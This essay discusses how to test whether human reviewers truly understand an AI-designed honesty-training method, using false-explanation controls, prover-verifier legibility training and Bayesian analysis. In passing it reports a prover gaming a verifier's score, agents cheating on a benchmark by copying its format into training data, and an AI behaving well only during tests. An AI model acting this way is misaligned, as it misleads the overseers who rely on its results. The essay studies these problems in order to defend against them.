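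A test can follow all six rules and still miss a misunderstanding that none of its questions touch. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the problem precisely. They describe someone's interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts every possible example into valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. Nobody can check every example, but this isn't necessary if people misunderstand the concept in only a few ways. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that, for every f in F,

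if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong, so a single poem exposes the mistake.

But S depends on F, so a test that works for people may not work for an AI. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When asked to produce or edit examples of concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40 per cent of each kind of task. They misjudged whether an example was valid about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Newer models would probably do better, but the argument about tests doesn't depend on the exact rates.

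The same problem can arise with people who learned a method from an AI. Examiners know the mistakes students make when people teach them, but students who learn from an AI's explanation may make different ones. The table shows how this could happen with the honesty method. Suppose the model normally says, wrongly, that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey.

| What the examinee thinks the training does | Will the model object to "Canberra is the capital of Australia"? | What will it say if a user offers a tip for "Ankara"? | Will it resist pressure better on topics it didn't train on? |
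|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it keep to its unpressured answers (correct) | No | Istanbul | Yes |
| Makes it tell the truth | No | Ankara | Yes |
| Makes it contradict whatever it is told | Yes | Istanbul | Yes |
| Protects only the facts in the training data | No | Istanbul | No |

If the second and third rows were the only misunderstandings, the first two questions would form a keystone set. But someone who holds the view in the fourth row would get both right, and an examiner who had never met that view would have no reason to ask the third question. (Running the trained model should confirm the answers in the first row before anyone uses them.)

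To find such misunderstandings, the examiner can ask a few pilot readers to explain the method in their own words. Baer and colleagues asked their 200 participants what pattern the AI had used, and 126 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line or how much it varied. For each wrong pattern, the examiner can write a question that readers would get wrong if they used that pattern to make their prediction.

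An estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing helps the examiner decide when to stop interviewing pilot readers. If 30 readers explain the method and six of them have a main idea that no other reader shares, the chance that the next reader will have a new one is about 6/30, or 20 per cent. With a figure that high, the examiner should interview more people before settling the questions.

### Giving some readers a false explanation

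The most direct check on a test is to give some readers a plausible false explanation. If they score as well as readers of the real one, the test doesn't measure understanding of the method.

The false account should be as long, technical and well written as the real one, and include most of the same steps. For the honesty method, it could claim that the agent checks every saved answer against an encyclopaedia, and that training teaches the model these facts so firmly that it won't abandon them under pressure. This sounds reasonable but leads to wrong predictions about topics where the model's ordinary answers are false.

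The two accounts have to disagree on enough of the questions. Suppose they disagree on a share d of the yes-or-no questions, and readers apply whichever account they have correctly with probability a. If the real account always leads to the right answer, its readers score a on average, while readers of the false one score (1 − d)a + d(1 − a). The difference is

d(2a − 1).

With a = 0.8, readers of the real account lead by 6 points if the accounts disagree on a tenth of the questions, and by 30 points if they disagree on half. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the examiner would need about 100 readers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller difference, and about five per group for the larger.

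The examiner should also give one group a short sheet of facts instead of an account. Readers of the false account should do worse than this group on the questions where the accounts disagree, because the false account gives them a reason to choose the wrong answer. Baer and colleagues' misplaced bands didn't push people clearly below chance, but the bands only drew attention to an irrelevant part of the graph and didn't suggest a wrong answer.

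Similar scores in two small groups don't prove that the test has failed. Baer and colleagues decided beforehand that a difference of less than 10 points wouldn't matter, and tested whether they could rule out anything larger. With 51 people in each group, they couldn't confirm that explanations with 85 per cent overlap were worse than perfect ones, or rule out a drop of more than 10 points.

Testers should also try giving some readers a true account that doesn't explain how the method works, such as a list of which models are easy to train and which benchmarks usually improve. Poché and colleagues recommend a similar control for tests that use language models in place of people. They did so after their fake explanation, which only revealed the hidden labels, beat all the real ones. If readers do well with an account that doesn't explain the method, the questions test general knowledge about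 training.

These controls require extra readers, and experts are expensive. Baer and colleagues paid £3 per person, or £600 for all 200, but their task required no expertise. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, four groups of 25 people would cost $30,000 for two hours each. The examiner should warn everyone that some accounts contain errors, and give out the real account afterwards. The people who will decide whether to rely on the method shouldn't take part, since a false account could still influence them later.

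### Having someone else explain the method

Readers of the AI's account may also do well on the test because the account contains hints that nobody has noticed. To check this, a second explainer describes the same method from its code, without seeing the first account or the questions. A person is the better choice if the organisation can afford one. A different AI costs less, but models trained on similar data may make related mistakes. If the two accounts disagree about what would happen in some case, an experiment can show which is right, and the case makes a good test question.

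Readers of the AI's account might score higher simply because that account is better. To find out, two people can each learn the method from a different account and then write questions. The average scores below are invented.

| | Questions from someone who learned from the AI's account | Questions from someone who learned from the second account |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the AI's account | 74 | 58 |
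| Readers of the second account | 61 | 65 |

Readers of the AI's account lead by 13 points on one set of questions and trail by 7 on the other. Much of the 13-point lead comes from having read the same account as the person who wrote the questions, because if the AI's account were simply better, its readers should lead on both sets.

The next table combines the two controls, again with invented scores. The real and false accounts give different answers to every question.

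| No account | AI's account | Second explainer's account | False account | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 74 | 72 | 36 | The test responds to what the accounts say about the method, and both real accounts convey it |
| 52 | 74 | 72 | 73 | The test doesn't measure understanding of the method |
| 71 | 74 | 73 | 70 | People can answer from background knowledge |
| 52 | 74 | 55 | 36 | The AI's account gives away answers or suits these questions, or the second account is poor |
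| 52 | 54 | 73 | 36 | The AI's account is poor, but the method can be explained |
| 52 | 37 | 73 | 36 | The AI's account contains the same mistake as the false one |
| 52 | 53 | 54 | 51 | The questions are too hard, or nobody learned anything |

With 25 readers per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 4 points, so differences of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. Questions from a second examiner would help distinguish the possible explanations for the fourth row.

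### Training an AI to write text that people can check

These rules and controls do not change the explainer. Some researchers have instead tried to train AI systems to write in a way that exposes their mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained two language models in alternating rounds, using school maths problems with known answers.

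1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it gets the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

Ideally, the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover, all of which are correct, and rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover wrote it. The prover and the verifier train on different halves of the problems.

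Kirchner and colleagues also measured whether people could check the solutions, giving contractors 45 seconds for each. When they rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew so strange that contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the full procedure, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. That prover also became more accurate than it was at the start, though less accurate than the one rewarded only for correct answers.

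A third version rewarded the prover only on the verifier's score. The prover eventually got fewer than 20 per cent of its training problems right but still scored well with the verifier. An organisation risks the same result if it trains an explainer only on its readers' test scores. The full procedure avoided this because the researchers had the right answers. Nobody has an answer key for the reasons given in an explanation of a training method, although experiments can test the explanation's predictions.

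The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one of the same size as the prover didn't become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, though they acknowledge that poorly chosen settings could also be responsible. If their suspicion is right, a copy of the AI that explains the method would be a bad choice for marking the test.

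Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the originals and 22.3 per cent for a model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs. This last model had no room to reason before it wrote its solution, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its poor result. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

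Kim and Lee measure faithfulness by how often the second model kept the original answer, which was 99.8 per cent of the time. This measure ignores how the answer was reached, so a rewritten solution could contain reasoning that the first model never used. Similarly, an account of a training method could predict the right results for the wrong reason. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a solution's correctness from the reasoning that produced it. Their training is meant to help people judge correctness, so it helps with verification more than with understanding.

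The sneaky role may be more useful to an examiner. An AI trained or instructed to write convincing false accounts could supply those used in the false-explanation control, and they would probably be harder to recognise as false than ones an examiner wrote quickly.

### How the six tests compare

No experiment has compared the six tests directly, so the ratings at the end of this section are judgements. Ratings marked † are based on reasoning alone, and the other ratings of resistance are based partly on at least one result from a related task. All the ratings are for examinees who have neither the account nor an AI to help them.

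An AI can't easily spoil a planted-fault test by giving answers away, because its account of the method can't show which copies the examiner will alter. An extension test is also hard to spoil, because it has no ready answer to give away. The two prediction tests get a medium rating, because the account can contain hints about how well the method usually works or what an obvious change would do. Rebuilding rates lowest, since the account already contains the instructions, although a repair task would rate higher. Teach-back is also weak, because people who repeat the account can sound as if they understand it. In the trial with children's medicine, some carers who could state the dose still measured it wrongly.

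An AI can coach readers most easily when all the questions look alike, as in forward simulation, or when everyone expects to be asked "why", as in teach-back. Alterations and repairs are harder to coach for because there are more possibilities, though an AI can still prepare readers for the obvious ones. Medical reviewers were best at spotting the flaw that their training emphasises, so coaching probably helps readers find planted faults too. An extension could involve so many different problems that an AI could hardly prepare readers for them.

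A simple false account can pass a forward simulation test, as the misleading explanation of the bail classifier would have. Counterfactual prediction rates highest on this criterion because altered cases can separate two rules that agree on all ordinary ones, provided that the examiner chooses an alteration on which the rules differ. Planted faults expose a false account only if they involve the part that is wrong. An examinee may rebuild a method that works while being wrong about why it works. Similarly, people improved AlphaTensor's scheme without knowing why it was good. In teach-back, the examinee can pass the false account on to everyone else.

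Fluent writing has little effect on a score that comes from an experiment. Hong and Roth's volunteers, for example, became much more confident after reading explanations but hardly more accurate. Planted faults should be similarly hard to influence, since retraining determines which copies are faulty. In rebuilding and extension, markers also judge a written plan, and good phrasing may raise its mark. Teach-back is the easiest to influence, because people tend to accept wrong answers that come with good arguments.

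The last way an AI can influence a test is through its account of the method, which can shape the questions and the marking or repeat what the examiner already believes. Forward simulation is the safest test because the cases are random and the results come from running the method. In counterfactual prediction, the account can still influence which parts the examiner thinks of changing. Examiners who plant faults, mark a rebuilt version or ask follow-up questions in a teach-back need to know what each part is for, and they have often learned this from the same account. For an extension, the examiner chooses the problem and judges the plan, but part of the score comes from a trained model.

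The time and labor figures are estimates for the honesty method. Forward simulation and counterfactual prediction each take less than a day of training, though forward simulation produces many more results from it. Planted faults take longer, and someone also has to write the altered copies. Rebuilding takes a few training runs and perhaps a programmer for each examinee. An extension also needs a control group of equally experienced people, and teach-back needs several newcomers for each examinee. Forward simulation requires the least skill from the examiner, who only has to choose cases and run the method. Designing alterations requires some knowledge of how the method works, and the other four tests require much more.

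Counterfactual prediction and extension are the only tests rated above low for resistance to the AI's influence, and counterfactual prediction takes far fewer resources. It is weak when an account of the method gives away the answers, but adding planted faults would make up for this.

| Test | Giving answers away | Coaching | Simple false account | Fluent writing | Shaping questions and marking | Cost | Skill needed from the examiner |
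|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Medium† | Low† | Low | High | High† | Low | Low |
| Counterfactual prediction | Medium† | Medium† | High | High | Medium† | Medium | Medium |
| Planted faults | High† | Medium | Medium† | High† | Low† | High | High |
| Rebuilding | Low† | Medium† | Medium† | Medium† | Low† | Medium | High |
| Extension | High† | High† | Medium | Medium† | Medium† | High | High |
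| Teach-back | Low | Low† | Low† | Low | Low† | Medium | High |

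## Turning test results into a decision to rely on the method

How far a pass should move a decision-maker depends on how often people pass without understanding. Suppose an organisation thinks a reviewer is as likely as not to understand Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing, the AI-designed honesty method. Of the people who understand it, 90 per cent pass the test. Of those who don't, 20 per cent pass anyway. If the reviewer passes, Bayes' rule gives

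P(understands | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

Now suppose that the AI's account gives away some of the answers, so that 60 per cent of the people who don't understand the method pass. A pass then raises the probability that the reviewer understands the method only from 50 to 60 per cent. Nobody could tell from the reviewer's score which of the two situations they were in.

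| Probability before the test | After a pass, if 20% pass without understanding | After a pass, if 60% do | After a fail, if 20% do | After a fail, if 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 39% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 82% | 60% | 11% | 20% |
| 80% | 95% | 86% | 33% | 50% |

Before it sees the test score, the organisation should write down how likely it thinks it is that people understand the method, because this estimate matters a lot. It could start from how often people with similar experience turned out to understand earlier methods.

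The 20 per cent also has to be estimated. If five of 25 people who read a false account pass, the estimate is 20 per cent, but with so few readers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 41 per cent. The probability that a reviewer who passes understands the method would then be between 69 and 93 per cent. Even this range may be too optimistic, because the real account can contain hints that the false one lacks.

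### From understanding to risk

A decision-maker also needs to know how much the reviewer's understanding reduces the risk of relying on the method. Let h be the probability that the method has a serious flaw that its good results hide, and u the probability that the reviewer understands the method. A reviewer who understands it notices the flaw with probability c₁, and one who doesn't notices it with probability c₀. If noticing a flaw is enough to stop the method, the chance that a flaw gets through is

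h × [u(1 − c₁) + (1 − u)(1 − c₀)].

Suppose h is 10 per cent, c₁ is 60 per cent, c₀ is 10 per cent, and u is 50 per cent before the test. The risk is then 6.5 per cent. A pass on the good test lowers it to 4.9 per cent, and a pass on the leaky test lowers it to 6.0 per cent. These inputs are invented, but an organisation that uses its own will often find that a pass changes the risk less than it expected.

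Even if the reviewer definitely understood the method, the risk would still be 4 per cent, because a well-understood method can fail for reasons that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their methods' improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked for damage only to maths, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and warn that other abilities may have suffered. A reviewer could therefore understand every step of the honesty method without knowing whether it made the model worse at translation.

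### Two passes with the same weakness

If a reviewer passes a second test with the same pass rates, applying Bayes' rule again gives a 95 per cent probability that they understand the method. This assumes that people who passed the first test without understanding are no more likely to pass the second than others who don't understand. If they passed because the account revealed the answers, and the second test draws on the same account, many of them will pass again.

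| Chance that someone who passed the first test without understanding passes the second | Probability of understanding after two passes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 100% | 80% |

The last figure is slightly lower than the 82 per cent after a single pass. People who understand the method sometimes make mistakes, in this example independently on each test, while people with the leaked answers never do. So a perfect record on two leaked tests is very slight evidence against understanding.

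Engineers have the same problem when they argue that safety-critical software is reliable. They used an argument with two parts, or legs, for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, call two arguments independent if each alone justifies 90 per cent confidence and both together justify 99 per cent. They think such independence is unlikely in practice. Even physicists around the world, who check one another's work, overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants for more than a century.

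They also show why more evidence of the same kind soon stops helping. If software handles 4,603 randomly chosen demands without failing, an engineer can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But this holds only if the test demands resemble real ones. Let A be that assumption and α the doubt that would remain if A were certain. If the engineer cautiously treats the claim as false whenever A is false, the total doubt is at most

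α × P(A) + (1 − P(A)).

With α at 1 per cent and P(A) at 99 per cent, the total is about 2 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would reduce α almost to zero, but the total would not fall below 1 per cent.

In a test of understanding, A could be the assumption that the account doesn't reveal the answers. If the examiner is 90 per cent sure of this, then by the same cautious reasoning, asking more prediction questions can't reduce the doubt below 10 per cent. A different kind of test, such as one with planted faults, would help more.

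Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked through an idealised case in more detail, in which one leg was a test of the software and the other was a mathematical proof that the software met its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. But they found other cases in which a second leg that entirely supported the claim lowered confidence in it, as in the last row of the table above. They take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

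Ten reviewers who learned a method from the same account and passed the same test provide much less than ten times the evidence of one. The same applies to the research behind a method. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI system is safe, but all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. Someone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

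### The part that safety rests on

Suppose a reviewer scores 90 per cent on a 40-question test of the honesty method, answering all 36 questions about the procedure correctly but missing all four about topics on which the model's ordinary answers are false. This reviewer would approve the method for a model with many false beliefs, and might not notice that training had made those beliefs harder to change. Knowing what the formatting examples are for doesn't make up for this, so the crucial parts of the test need their own pass marks.

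To find the crucial parts, the examiner can write out the argument for relying on the method and strike out one premise at a time. A premise is crucial if the conclusion no longer follows without it. For the honesty method, crucial premises include that the model's answers are mostly right when it isn't under pressure, and that it will face pressure from users rather than instructions to lie. The number of training examples isn't a premise. Someone who learned the method independently of the AI's account should check the list, because the account may have left a premise out.

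Setting a separate pass mark for each premise makes it more likely that someone who answers most questions correctly will fail the test. With eight yes-or-no questions on a premise and a pass mark of seven, someone guessing passes about 4 per cent of the time, and someone who answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time passes 81 per cent of the time. But if the test covers three premises, the second person passes all three parts only 54 per cent of the time. With 16 questions on each premise and a pass mark of 13, that person's chance of passing all three parts rises to 81 per cent, and someone guessing passes any one part about 1 per cent of the time. It makes sense to shorten the rest of the test to make room for the extra questions.

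### Who has to pass, and when they have to pass again

Each member of a team can pass the test on their own part while nobody understands how the parts fit together. One colleague may know that the honesty method can make a model defend false answers, and another may know what the safety audit covered. Only someone who knows both will ask whether the audit would have revealed the problem. At least one person should therefore pass the test on every crucial premise, while the others can specialise.

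One person who understands the method is too few, because that person may leave or may have passed the test by luck. But adding people helps less than it seems to if they all learned the method from the same account. Suppose a third of the method's possible flaws can't be noticed from the account, and each reader notices 90 per cent of the rest. One reader then notices 60 per cent of all flaws, two notice 66 per cent and three notice just under 67 per cent. A second reviewer who learned the method from its code could notice some of the flaws that the account's readers can't, and would add much more than a third or fourth reader of the account.

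A reasonable minimum is for two people to pass the test, both with the authority to stop the method's use and each having learned it from a different source. The organisation should name them before the test. If it instead tests ten people and requires any two to pass, and each has a 20 per cent chance of passing without understanding the method, the group will meet the requirement 62 per cent of the time even if nobody understands it.

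A pass applies to the version of the method that the person was tested on. Suppose a programmer later adds a step that drops every saved answer that disagrees with an encyclopaedia. Someone who remembers the old version will still say that training teaches the model to defend "Istanbul" as the capital of Turkey, which is no longer true. After each edit, the organisation can check the list of premises and retest people only on those the change affects.

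Changes outside the method can matter as much as changes to it. A new model may lose the right answer under pressure instead of withholding it. Further training for other tasks may undo the method's effect. Chen and colleagues note that test questions become too easy as models improve, so the evaluation may also need replacing.

### After a failure

The organisation should first find out whether the poor results came from the test, the account or the method. It can do this by testing people who have reproduced the method and people who have read a second account of it. If the problem was the first account, the reviewers can study the better one and take a new test.

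The organisation should set a limit on the number of attempts before testing starts. Someone who doesn't understand the method, with an independent 20 per cent chance of passing each attempt, has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. In practice people also learn the style of the questions, so the figure could be higher.

Simplifying the method may help when good explanations don't, since it leaves less to understand. *Automation collapse*, an essay on using AI to automate safety research, suggests simplifying the research process as well. Researchers could train a model only to rewrite situations until another model misbehaves, instead of letting an AI agent design any experiment to expose a bad model. This narrower process would be easier for people to analyse, and it could run on weaker AI systems that are easier to contain. One of the essay's writers says in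 a comment under it that such a simplification won't always exist but is worth looking for.

Another response is to restrict how people use the method. A company could use the honesty-trained model to answer quiz questions, where users can look up the answers, but not to report on the model's own behaviour. This works only if the company knows which uses are safe. A reviewer who failed the questions about false beliefs is poorly equipped to judge that, so someone who passed them should decide.

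The organisation can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' understanding, such as a replication by another team or a long trial in a setting where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. More benchmark scores from the same researchers wouldn't add much.

If none of this is enough, the organisation should decline to use the method, though how much it loses by declining depends on the alternative. For honesty under pressure, the best human proposal scored lower than the AI's, but reviewers who understand the human proposal might reasonably prefer it. If the only alternative is to release the model without any honesty training, a poorly understood method with good results could be the better choice, provided that nobody treats the model as safer than the evidence shows.

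### Whether to require understanding at all

Some people would object to this whole procedure because they think good results or a reliable AI can substitute for human understanding, while others think nothing can.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth compares people who hand alignment research to an AI to the client in a comic video, who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert can't get the client to see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that they, like the client, wouldn't know what to ask for or which answers make sense. They also couldn't fix their mistakes by trial and error, because they wouldn't notice them. He thinks the best remedy is for the client to have some expertise, and he expects even incomplete knowledge to help. That is a good reason to report how well a reviewer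 understands the method, not only whether they passed.

In a review posted under the essay, a reviewer replies that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. Most mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found. If this weren't generally true, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anybody, which the reviewer doubts. The reviewer still thinks that people should move one step at a time and have strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

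This reply is convincing for mistakes that somebody points out, but less so for omissions, because a reader can confirm a particular gap much more easily than rule out others. It also depends on the checkers being competent, which is what a test of understanding measures.

*Automation collapse* argues that if people check an AI-designed safety method only by testing how the resulting models behave, their confidence depends on the claim that the tests would catch an unsafe model. That claim needs as much scrutiny as a safety method written by people, even if nobody looks inside the AI's method. If people want to check the AI's reasoning instead, the essay recommends deciding beforehand who will do it and what evidence they will accept.

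This argument allows a compromise in which people must understand the evaluation but not the method. Someone could know nothing about how the honesty method pairs its prompts and still have good reason to think a dishonest model would do badly on the benchmark. But the evaluation and the method are hard to separate completely. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents cheated by copying a benchmark's format into their training data. The score would have misled a reviewer who knew the benchmark thoroughly but never looked at the training data.

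Researchers have a reason to look for a bug in the code that makes a method look bad, but they may never look for a bug in the scoring program that makes it look good. Over repeated experiments, they therefore tend to remove the first kind and leave the second. Someone who understands the code can find either kind. But nobody can tell how a trained model will behave just by reading the training code, so people need the experiments as well.

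### When results or a reliable AI might be enough

People have often used things successfully long before they could explain them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but scientists didn't work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until the 1970s. Requiring an explanation first would have done a lot of harm. But patients could tell whether their headaches went away, and doctors could learn about side effects from those who had them. Alignment researchers can't safely learn from failures of a very capable AI in this way. The comparison with aspirin works much better for a small model that answers quiz questions.

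People also rely on work they can't follow when they trust the process that produced it. A student who can't check a string theory textbook can still trust it, knowing that physicists with a good record wrote it and other physicists reviewed it. Researchers could build similar trust in an AI by giving it problems of increasing difficulty. If good performance on the easiest problems predicts good performance on harder ones that people can still check, researchers have some reason to expect the pattern to continue on problems people can't check.

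Bowkis and colleagues see a weakness in this. Suppose developers train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will then be good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may learn their flaws. And if people can't judge the new tests either, they can't measure whether the skill carried over. As a partial solution, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the AI's training data ends, whose answers don't depend on what a reviewer finds convincing.

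Human reviewers make many mistakes, which strengthens the case for deferring to an AI. The medical reviewers in the *BMJ* trial missed about seven in ten major errors. If an AI were better than the people it would replace at every relevant skill, and at least as trustworthy, keeping those people in charge could make the outcome worse. Measuring its skill seems feasible, but its trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because an AI that behaved well only during tests would pass them. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, whereas many copies of one AI could share a flaw. An organisation can still treat an AI's verdict as evidence without letting it settle the matter.

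Delay may be the most practical objection to requiring that people understand a method before relying on it, but they need to understand only the methods they intend to use. At two weeks each, one reviewer would need 20 weeks to understand the best methods for all ten kinds of bad behaviour. Understanding all 1,601 proposals from Chen and colleagues' agents would take one reviewer more than three years, even at half a day each, and a competitor who skipped this step would be far ahead.

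That reply is weaker when a decision depends on a large body of research instead of one method. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI could select the few most important papers for people to read, but people would have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Reviewers could test that judgement by studying a random sample of the papers it left out. If none of 30 sampled papers would change the decision, the reviewers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of the rest would, provided they understand the papers well enough to tell.
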